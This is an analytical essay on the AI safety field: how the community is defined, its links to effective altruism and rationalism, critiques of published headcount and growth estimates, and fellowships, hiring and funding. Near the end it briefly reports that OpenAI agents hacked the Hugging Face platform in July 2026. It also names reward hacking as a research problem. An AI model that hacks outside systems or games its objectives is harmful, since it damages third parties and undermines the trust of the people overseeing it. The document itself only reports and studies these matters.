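# How the AI safety research community has grown, changed its beliefs and influenced policy

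## What counts as the AI safety community

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term for everything done to prevent harm over a system's lifetime, from technical controls to company procedures and government standards. Alignment is one technical problem within AI safety: keeping the aims and behaviour of a very capable system compatible with human values, even in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to make it fail. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. It does this without malice, because its builders specified a goal that left out most of what they cared about.

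Such worries became an engineering agenda in 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists that paper's five problems, which include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task its designers meant, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

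The AI safety community is the set of people who work on or campaign about severe risks from advanced AI and who share organisations, funders, forums and training programmes. It began with a few dozen people on transhumanist mailing lists and now has research institutes, grant-makers, conference papers and protest groups. When people disagree about how much it has grown, how far its beliefs have drifted, what influence it has had on policy, or whether its radicals helped or hurt its moderates, they are often talking about different sets of people.

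### Employer, research topic or belief

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. Under the test they favour, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They suspect most safety researchers would accept this test if asked, but show that these researchers often apply a narrower one in practice, reserving the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, which research gets taken seriously, and which experts politicians hear from.

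The easiest way to define the community is to list the organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and add up their staff. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Counting by employer suits questions about jobs and budgets, since organisations publish staff pages and funders publish grants. It works badly for universities, and for large AI companies, where somebody has to decide which of several thousand employees work on safety.

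If the AI safety community is defined by research topic, it includes anyone who does safety research, wherever they work and whatever they believe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic literature for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened the 2,783 candidates and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for instance classifiers that fail on mislabelled or corrupted data. Researchers can work on that problem without having a view on human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review leaves out the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It therefore misses much of what the community's core members write for each other.

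Even people who count by topic disagree about what to include. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study highly critical of the field, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. The models applied definitions that the researchers wrote, which the paper describes as its main design decision. It defines safety as work on aligning or interpreting highly capable systems, or on securing them against misuse or loss of control. It classes robustness work on narrow or already deployed models separately, as reliability. A paper on mislabelled training data can therefore count as safety research for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh but not for Silva.

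The remaining option is to define the community by belief, as everyone who thinks that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing it deserves priority. This definition includes unpaid forum writers, campaigners and sympathetic officials, whom a staff list or a paper search would miss. It is the hardest to apply, because it requires asking people what they think.

A computer science professor might study how tiny changes to an image can fool the software in a car, publish at a leading machine learning conference, and consider talk of extinction a distraction. A search by topic in the style of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would include her, since such attacks fall under one of their eight categories of risk. A count by employer would leave her out because she works for a university, and so would a count by belief. If she took a grant from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency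 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022 until his exchange collapsed, she would appear in a funder's records as part of the field, even though her opinions had not changed. Some of the fund's money did release computer science professors from teaching, and the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that recipients could treat it as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. A careers adviser who steers students into alignment work but never writes a paper would be included by employer and by belief, but missed by a search of the literature.

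### An epistemic community

Ahmed is also the lead author of the fullest argument for treating all this as one community with shared beliefs, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). She wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, then her colleagues at Princeton. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. They asked how people build and maintain an epistemic community around AI safety, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values and ways of establishing knowledge, and whom policymakers consult. They started in 2022 with the Future Fund, looking at what it funded and who did the work, and then analysed four sites where the community produces and spreads its ideas.

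- **Web forums and career advice.** Members post research on forums without peer review and build on each other's posts quickly. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect. In its early advice AI safety scored well on all three.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers.** These turn the moral concern into technical problems.
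- **Prize competitions.** Sponsors offer money for work on questions the community cares about, which draws in outsiders.

On this account, the community holds together because recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and goes to work for a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the forums. Each step gives the student both information and colleagues. Because members spread out through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

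In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed adds that members tended to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophers, and had read the same few books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which comes from outside the academic dispute, similarly describes how researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

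The study appeared in a special issue produced by critics. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that she belongs to the community of social scientists that people might label AI ethics, and that the contributors helped review each other's papers. This is a reason to read the study's evaluative passages with care. Its description of the community is less contentious, since the community's own forum also describes AI safety as an "intellectual community".

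The choice of sites is a bigger problem. Committed people gather around forums, forecasts and prizes, so a study of these will tend to find a coherent group and miss people like the professor who works on car software. Ahmed's interviews also suggest that members share beliefs less closely than the phrase "epistemic community" implies. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, but that not all of them identified with the movements around AI safety. Some wore effective altruism merchandise but said they just liked the community. This is a good reason to define the community by shared institutions as well as shared concern, and to measure beliefs separately.

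### The neighbouring movements

Effective altruism, which supplies much of AI safety's money and staff, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Philosophers at Oxford were among its founders. Its early recommendations included deworming medicine for children in poor countries and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Many members later took up longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. If that is right, preventing extinction is one of the best things a person can do, and AI could cause extinction.

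The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members study clear reasoning and have discussed AI risk for longer than almost anyone. The two movements overlap heavily. According to the forum essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, both cultures admire rigour and brilliant individual work, and think less of people who start organisations and coordinate others. The essay is a complaint, but such preferences probably affected which parts of the field grew.

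Transhumanism is older than both. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome present human limits, such as ageing and the capacity of the brain. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related movements. Torres spent ten years in these circles and is now one of their harshest critics. Both argue that the leading AI companies grew out of these movements, and Torres told Hendrix that AI safety did too. Torres also conceded that many employees of those companies reject the ideas or have never noticed the connection.

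Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Their movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. They are outside the AI safety community under any of the definitions above and are among its main opponents, though the two groups share some intellectual origins.

### Money, framing and timing

Resource mobilisation theory, which sociologists developed in the 1970s, holds that social movements grow when they can collect money, time, skills and organisation and put them to use. It challenged the earlier view that movements arise mainly from grievances, because grievances are much more common than lasting movements. AI safety fits the theory unusually well, because its members have a word for this activity, "field-building". EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual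 community. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruitment and training, though it does a good deal of that recruiting itself and so is likely to view the method favourably.

Framing is how people present a problem, including what it consists of, who suffers from it and who should act. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treats safety as protection from harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and recommends independent audits. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A system could meet the standards in either document without meeting those in the other. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris contested the catastrophic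 framing. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a notion loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI could put civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under one heading. This looseness helps build coalitions, but it also makes it hard to tell afterwards which group's idea of safety prevailed.

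Political opportunity theorists, including Sidney Tarrow and Doug McAdam, argue that a movement's success depends heavily on whether outside institutions are open to pressure at the time, as they may be after a shock or when those in power disagree with each other. For many years, the AI safety movement relied on quiet access to people in power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a discourse held largely in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. This approach works only while those executives and policymakers are willing to listen.

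November 2022 is a useful test of these ideas because funding fell as opportunity grew. FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved. Later that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and journalists and officials began asking about the dangers of AI. Ahmed recalls wondering with her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had vanished by 2023, but the community grew. This is consistent with resource mobilisation theory, since other donors remained, but a theory based only on money would hardly have predicted the attention that followed. The episode also complicates claims about influence. After ChatGPT, officials had a reason to act on AI whether or not anyone had spent twenty years preparing arguments for them, so crediting the community with a law requires some idea of what those officials would have done without the community.

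## Counting people and organisations

The usual figures for the size of the AI safety field come from two counts by McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) found about 300 people doing technical research and about 100 doing non-technical work such as policy and governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found about 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The 80,000 Hours figure of over a thousand people by 2025 relies on McAleese.

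Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend 20 hours a week on AI safety count as one. In 2022 McAleese counted only work that aims to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on self-driving car safety and biased algorithms. He gave no definition in 2025. When a reader asked whether the new count covered only misalignment, he replied that the technical organisations work on many subjects, including alignment, security and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

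### How the counts work

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He recorded when each one started and, if it had closed, when it did. He estimated how many FTEs worked on safety at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn entry and publications, and calls each estimate an "intuitive guess". For every year from 2010 to 2025, he added up the FTEs at the organisations active that year, plotted the totals and fitted a curve to them.

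McAleese's technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, of whom 604 work at organisations that still exist. The biggest entries are the British government's AI Security Institute (50), the AI company Anthropic (40) and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities (31). His non-technical list has 49 organisations with 500 FTEs. Its biggest entry is the European AI Office (50), which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, and the British institute appears again with another 25. Together with their American counterpart, these two bodies employ about an eighth of the whole field by his count, though some of their civil servants may not consider themselves part of the AI safety community.

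The technical totals rise roughly exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage every year. If a field starts with $N_0$ people and grows at a yearly rate $r$, then after $t$ years it has

$$N(t) = N_0(1+r)^t$$

people, and it doubles every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. McAleese's fitted rate for technical FTEs is 21% a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.191, or 3.6 years. For the number of technical organisations he gets 24% a year, or 3.2 years.

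His non-technical figures are harder to interpret. He reports that a straight line fits them well and that they grow by about 30% a year. A straight line means the same number of people join each year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger, and the 30% must be some kind of average over the period.

### Why the growth rates disagree

The published totals imply faster growth than the fitted curves. An increase from 400 people to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years. By the same totals, technical work grew by 26% a year and non-technical work by 71%. One commenter on the 2025 analysis put the growth of AI capabilities research at 30–40% a year. Safety research would fall further behind that each year if it grew at 21%, while the field as a whole would roughly keep up if it grew at 40%.

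Part of the explanation is that the curves cover 15 years, including a slow decade before 2020, while the two totals cover only the three busiest years. But the fitted rate also depends on a questionable assumption. In 2025 McAleese gave each organisation its present headcount in every year since it started. He lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so his graph shows 30 there in 2010, the year the company began. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the world doing this kind of research then, but the graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to this assumption. His 2022 model, in which each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, was more realistic.

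The newer assumption ignores hiring by existing organisations, so the total can rise only when a new organisation starts. The FTE curve therefore tracks the number of organisations, weighted by each one's current size, and the growth rates of 21% and 24% are nearly the same measurement. The assumption also produces some odd jumps. McAleese's technical list implies 56 FTEs in 2015 and 108 in 2016, because OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and three other research groups are all dated 2016 and counted at their current size from that year.

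The list counts few people in the early years, so a single entry can change the estimated growth rate a lot. The list implies 50 technical FTEs in 2010, and growth from there to 604 is 18% a year. Excluding DeepMind's 30 FTEs from the 2010 count raises the rate to 26%.

The most recent years are distorted too. One reader thought the 2025 figures looked as if growth was levelling off, but McAleese replied that the year still had more than three months to run. Young organisations are also usually small, and they enter the graph at their current size. The entries dating from 2025 total only 24 FTEs, against 136 for those from 2023. If the 2025 organisations grow, a future version of the graph will show that growth in 2025, whenever it actually happened.

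Coverage changed as well. Matching the two sets of tables row by row gives a rough idea of where the extra people came from.

| FTEs | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
| 2025: organisations also on the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| 2025: organisations that existed by 2022 but were not on that list | 143 | 128 |
| 2025: organisations that started in 2023 or later | 238 | 195 |
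| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

(The non-technical table has 45 of the 49 organisations, which is why it adds up to 489 and not 500.)

Most of the growth on the technical side looks real. The 2022 total included 80 people listed as "other", mainly independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes whom McAleese found by going through the AI Alignment Forum's authors. The 2025 list has no such category but does include training programmes and some individual researchers, so the 143 and the 80 probably overlap. Most of the increase comes from organisations that did not exist in 2022. Organisations on both lists grew only slightly, from 195 FTEs to 223. Anthropic went from 15 to 40, but the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, moved from technical research to advocacy.

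The non-technical growth rate of 71% is more doubtful, because McAleese had not included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which had all existed for years by 2022. Excluding the 128 FTEs at such organisations lowers the growth rate, before rounding, from 78% a year to 61%. That is still very fast, and much of the remaining growth came from the European AI Office and the government institutes.

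The 2022 figure is also uncertain. McAleese added up a lower and an upper bound for each organisation, getting a range of 140 to 761 people and a central estimate of 363. Adding up bounds exaggerates the uncertainty unless the estimates all err in the same direction. Measured against the 2025 count, which has no ranges, the field has grown by 13% a year if it had 761 people in 2022 and by 99% a year if it had 140.

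McAleese checked his old model against the new data. Extended to 2025, the curve he fitted in 2022 gives 484 technical FTEs, about 20% below his count of 604 (corrected from 620). Most of the error comes from the curve's starting point, which was only about 200 in 2022, although he had just counted 277. At the model's growth rate of 28% a year, 277 would have become 581 by 2025, very close to his count. The forecast for organisations was much less accurate. In 2022 he knew of about 20 technical organisations and expected 40 by 2029, but 39 of the technical organisations on his 2025 list already existed in 2022, according to the list's own dates.

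### Errors and omissions

The first version of the 2025 list mistakenly included Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese now lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, still as many as DeepMind's entire technical safety staff.

In that comparison, DeepMind's figure is probably less reliable than Apart's. One reader was surprised that the list had so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic (40) and DeepMind (30), and another thought that DeepMind's team now had more than 40 people. The list has only 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. McAleese said he had counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and estimated their size from the companies' published research agendas. He accepted that he could be underestimating companies that were growing quickly, and added that many other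 employees may work on safety some of the time. An FTE count should in principle include the time they spend on it, but outsiders can't know how much that is.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, gave a higher count for these companies. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese counts only 25 people at OpenAI, including non-technical staff, and six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Olson presumably defined safety work more broadly, though as Mentat complains, it is unclear what she was measuring. Replacing the 105 people McAleese lists at these companies with her 373 would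 raise his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370.

Counting by employer also works poorly for universities. A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which leaves out academics who work on safety under another label. McAleese agreed that he was using this number as a proxy for the number of people working on AI safety, and said he might add a category for such academics. The same researcher reported that CHAI itself had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list had 10. The revised list still has 10. In 2022 McAleese had first listed 30 for CHAI, then cut the figure to 25 after readers commented. Much of the apparent drop from 25 to 10 may therefore come from how he judged who at CHAI works on safety, rather than from staff leaving.

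The non-technical list, by contrast, overcounts. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that McAleese lists with 25 FTEs, said that its work ranges over AI ethics, governance and the humanities. Perhaps a quarter of it, or about six FTEs, concerns the governance of very powerful AI. He expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as Ada Lovelace. McAleese replied that he had guessed what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower this figure. The published table still lists 25 FTEs, compared with 4 in 2022, so nearly all of the centre's apparent growth comes from overcounting.

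Chinese researchers are largely absent from the lists. The CHAI researcher noted that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety, and suggested looking first at Chinese research institutes. The revised technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has four Chinese organisations, with 35 FTEs between them. McAleese mostly found English-speaking members of the community, probably because he searched where they would look.

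Lists like this also tend to miss organisations that have closed. The technical list gives closing dates for only three entries. Encultured AI, a small company on the 2022 list, is missing from the 2025 list, which gives no closing date for it. Omitting defunct organisations makes the past look smaller and growth look faster, which partly offsets the effect of projecting present headcounts backwards.

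The technical count is probably too low. One commenter inferred that the current figure might be 50–100% short because McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, from under 50 technical researchers in 2016 to over 100. That estimate seems too high, since much of the revision comes from the changed assumption about headcounts. A fairer test is 2022, for which McAleese counted 277 technical FTEs at the time and the new list implies 386. This is an upward revision of 39% in three years, and some of it also comes from the changed assumption.

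### Other estimates

Before 2022 the numbers were even rougher. McAleese collected several, ranging from about 50 technical researchers in 2020 to 450 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had estimated that there were about 100 researchers in 2022 by multiplying ten groups by ten people. He later told McAleese that this figure was off the top of his head and missed a year's growth, and that he now preferred 300. His revised figure agrees with McAleese's, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because people who make such estimates read and reuse each other's work. 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate of 300 drew on AI Watch, a database that, according to another commenter, left out several of the best-known safety organisations.

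Counting supporting staff can change the total more than any of these errors. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, January 2023) raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton thought about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, though he was very unsure. Including them would have brought the total to about 1,200 people in early 2023, more than McAleese found in late 2025.

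80,000 Hours now thinks that even 1,100 is probably too low, because it covers only organisations that brand their work as AI safety. Its page *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from AI, about as many as work for the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same figure but notes that not all of these people work on AI systems that might seek power. Neither page explains the estimate. Todd told a newsletter reader that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at predicting events), but that these were unpublished. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that the people working on misalignment alone number "thousands rather than tens of thousands".

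| Who counts as working on AI safety | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff at four AI companies, early 2026 | about 373 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat |
| Full-time workers on existential risk from AI, including independent researchers, 2022 | 363 (140–761) | McAleese |
| People working directly on existential risk from AI, 2023 | 400 (200–1,000) | Hilton |
| The same, plus people in complementary roles, 2023 | about 1,200 | Hilton |
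| FTEs at listed AI safety organisations, 2025 | about 1,100 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| People focused on the most important AI risks, whoever employs them | a few thousand | 80,000 Hours |
| People working on misalignment | thousands | Todd |

The number of BlueDot Impact graduates working in AI safety favours the higher figures. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, about nine in ten of them would have come through the courses of one seven-person organisation. The field is probably a good deal bigger than that, and BlueDot's graduates probably also include many people whom McAleese would not count.

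## Hiring, training and funding

People usually enter AI safety in stages. They take an introductory course such as BlueDot's, then perhaps a technical bootcamp or research fellowship, and then look for a job at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government institute. Most of the statistics on each stage come from the organisations that run it, which have an interest in showing that their programmes work.

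Course enrolments mainly measure curiosity, since most of the people BlueDot has reached do not work full time in the field. Bootcamp attendance comes closer to measuring skill. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, prepares engineers for alignment work and pays for their travel, accommodation and meals. Fellowships resemble the job more closely, since fellows typically spend two to five months on a research project with an experienced mentor.

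Fellowships have far more applicants than places. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes, cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30 people. These rates don't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the work. Adding up applications also overstates the number of people applying, because one person can apply to several programmes.

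### Where the fellows go

MATS, which places fellows with mentors in Berkeley and London, is the largest technical programme. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, so a lack of willing mentors was probably not the main limit on the number of places.

MATS reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents to a 2024 MATS survey did alignment work. That figure covers jobs and internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad) and independent alignment research. The website's category also includes security, so the share of alumni working on alignment could have fallen by more than the two percentages suggest.

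The finding that 78% of alumni were doing alignment work comes from a survey answered by 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programmes. About 56 of the roughly 157 alumni therefore reported doing such work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. Another MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. MATS warns that these too are "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni", and that what alumni say about how much the programme helped them is only their opinion.

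People described as "working on AI safety" may also be independent researchers or PhD students. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of the fellows who received an extension to continue their research after the main programme were working full time on AI safety within five months. A third of all the extension fellows were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs and 6% worked at technical safety organisations, which adds up to 61%. Another 17% had not found employment. All these percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so the group probably had 18 members, of whom one had joined a technical safety organisation. A headcount based on staff pages would miss most of those doing independent research or PhDs.

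*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships. Of these, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the graduates of every programme counts many people more than once. The study misses anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, possibly including people who regretted it or moved on to something unrelated. The author used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and advises readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

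None of these figures includes the people the programmes rejected, which makes it hard to know what a fellowship achieves. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty chooses people who might well have entered the field anyway. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. MATS may now be able to do this, because in summer 2026 it replaced separate reviews by each research stream with a central one. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows that cohort's applicants through the process. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the track totals overlap here too.

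### Job advertisements

In October 2026 LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told the company's Talent Connect conference that AI safety vacancies had risen 91% in twelve months. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported the figure in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026; roughly, "Companies are sharply increasing hiring of AI safety specialists"). LinkedIn announced the same day that global hiring was 30% below its pre-pandemic level, so the increase came in a weak job market.

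InternetUA gives neither LinkedIn's definition of an AI safety job nor the number of vacancies behind the percentage. Its examples suggest a very broad definition. They include a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team (paid up to $325,000), an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules in areas such as child protection, a Google strategist for child and family safety policy, and a Meta programme manager in governance, risk and compliance. Few of these jobs have much to do with losing control of advanced AI, and McAleese might not have counted any of them in 2022.

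Judging by job vacancies, companies increased their hiring for AI deployment faster than their hiring for safety. Vacancies for specialists who install AI in customers' businesses rose 226%, and those for AI forensic analysts, who investigate AI systems, rose 169%.

Data on AI jobs often relies on broad definitions. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) uses figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast, which counts an advertisement as an AI job if it lists a single AI-related skill. Lightcast updates its list of skills every year, so some of the change over time can come from changes to the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a stricter definition in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. It counts only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, and it trained a classifier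 to find them in American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. A similar classifier for AI safety jobs would be helpful, but its developers would first have to decide which jobs qualify, such as whether to include a strategist at Google.

The nearest thing to a narrow count of AI safety jobs is the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists only jobs that its staff think can help reduce the largest risks from AI. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that the average number of listings per month rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, a 67% increase. Most of that rise happened during 2023, and listings then levelled off until a record month in January 2025. 80,000 Hours got better at finding jobs over the period, so the true increase was probably smaller. The board also gives only a partial view of the market. Non-profits posted the most jobs, but they are the employers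 80,000 Hours knows best, and employers often fill senior posts without advertising them.

### Vacancies, hires and headcount

If employers open $\lambda$ posts a month and each stays open for an average of $D$ months, then the number open at any one time is about

$$V = \lambda D.$$

A 91% rise in open vacancies could mean that employers are creating 91% more posts, which would be evidence of growth. It could equally mean that they are creating 38% more posts and taking 38% longer to fill them (1.38 × 1.38 is about 1.9), which would partly be evidence of a shortage. A count of newly posted advertisements would not be affected by how long posts take to fill, but InternetUA does not make clear whether LinkedIn counted new advertisements or open vacancies.

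METR is an example of the shortage of AI safety staff. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in mid-2026 that it wanted to become many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find the people. 金融界 covered the interview in Chinese in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), whose title begins, roughly, "Even $500,000 a year can't attract people". METR then had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The year before, McAleese had listed 31 technical staff there. A month after the interview, METR was offering $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist, according to Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile commentary on the advertisement. METR's vacancies and pay alone would suggest that it was growing much faster than it was.

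Hiring can also rise without the field growing, because researchers move between employers. In August 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and then announced that he would join METR. His move gives METR a hire and may leave Anthropic with a vacancy, but it doesn't change the number of people in the field. The field grows only when more people enter it than leave, and an employer's hiring figures usually don't show where its recruits came from.

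METR struggles to hire, yet fellowships reject most applicants and some of their graduates have no job. The most likely explanation is that these candidates lack the experience employers want. Most of the AI jobs that 80,000 Hours lists are for people with one to nine years' experience, and employers often tell it that they want people with much more. A few months of mentoring won't produce many candidates for a $500,000 post. Training more beginners could therefore leave METR's shortage almost unchanged for several years, while increasing the number of people competing for junior jobs.

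### What the money pays for

Like many of the field's non-profits, METR depends on donations. It does not take money from the leading AI companies or their employees, which protects its independence but rules out some of the richest people who care about the subject. Relying on a few donors is also risky, as the collapse of FTX showed.

Training is expensive. For summer 2027, MATS is offering each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. With 120 fellows, as in 2026, that would come to about $5.2 million, before housing, food, travel and MATS's own staff. Its new residency, for researchers who want to spend six to 24 months on their own agenda, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people a year. A full intake would cost $4.7–8.6 million a year in salaries alone.

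Spending can therefore grow much faster than the number of people. The MATS stipend is rising from $1,250 a week in winter 2027 to about $1,600 that summer, so the same stipend budget would support about a fifth fewer fellows. The salary at the top of METR's August range would be enough to pay 26 fellows' stipends for the summer.

Totals of philanthropic grants also exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. They normally exclude free computing too, which METR accepts from the companies it evaluates. Ottenheimer points out that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI. He thinks this compromised the work. The credits were a large contribution to safety research, but they would not appear in any foundation's accounts.

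### Do fellowships mainly supply the labs?

A common complaint is that donors pay to train people to reduce the risks from AI, and the companies creating those risks then hire them. MATS's mentors include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and cleverhack notes that the programme frequently leads to jobs at such labs. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, hundreds of BlueDot's graduates work at organisations such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Labs can offer recruits shares, which METR cannot. If those recruits improve the companies' products, or make the companies look more responsible than they are, the donors may be worsening the problem they want to solve.

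The available numbers give the complaint only limited support. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* names three alumni who worked on capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though one combined this with alignment. The third worked with start-ups meant to improve safety. Most scholars in the 2024 extension wanted to join a leading lab, but MATS found no clear case of one who had planned to and succeeded. That result is two years old, however, and covers a small group soon after it finished.

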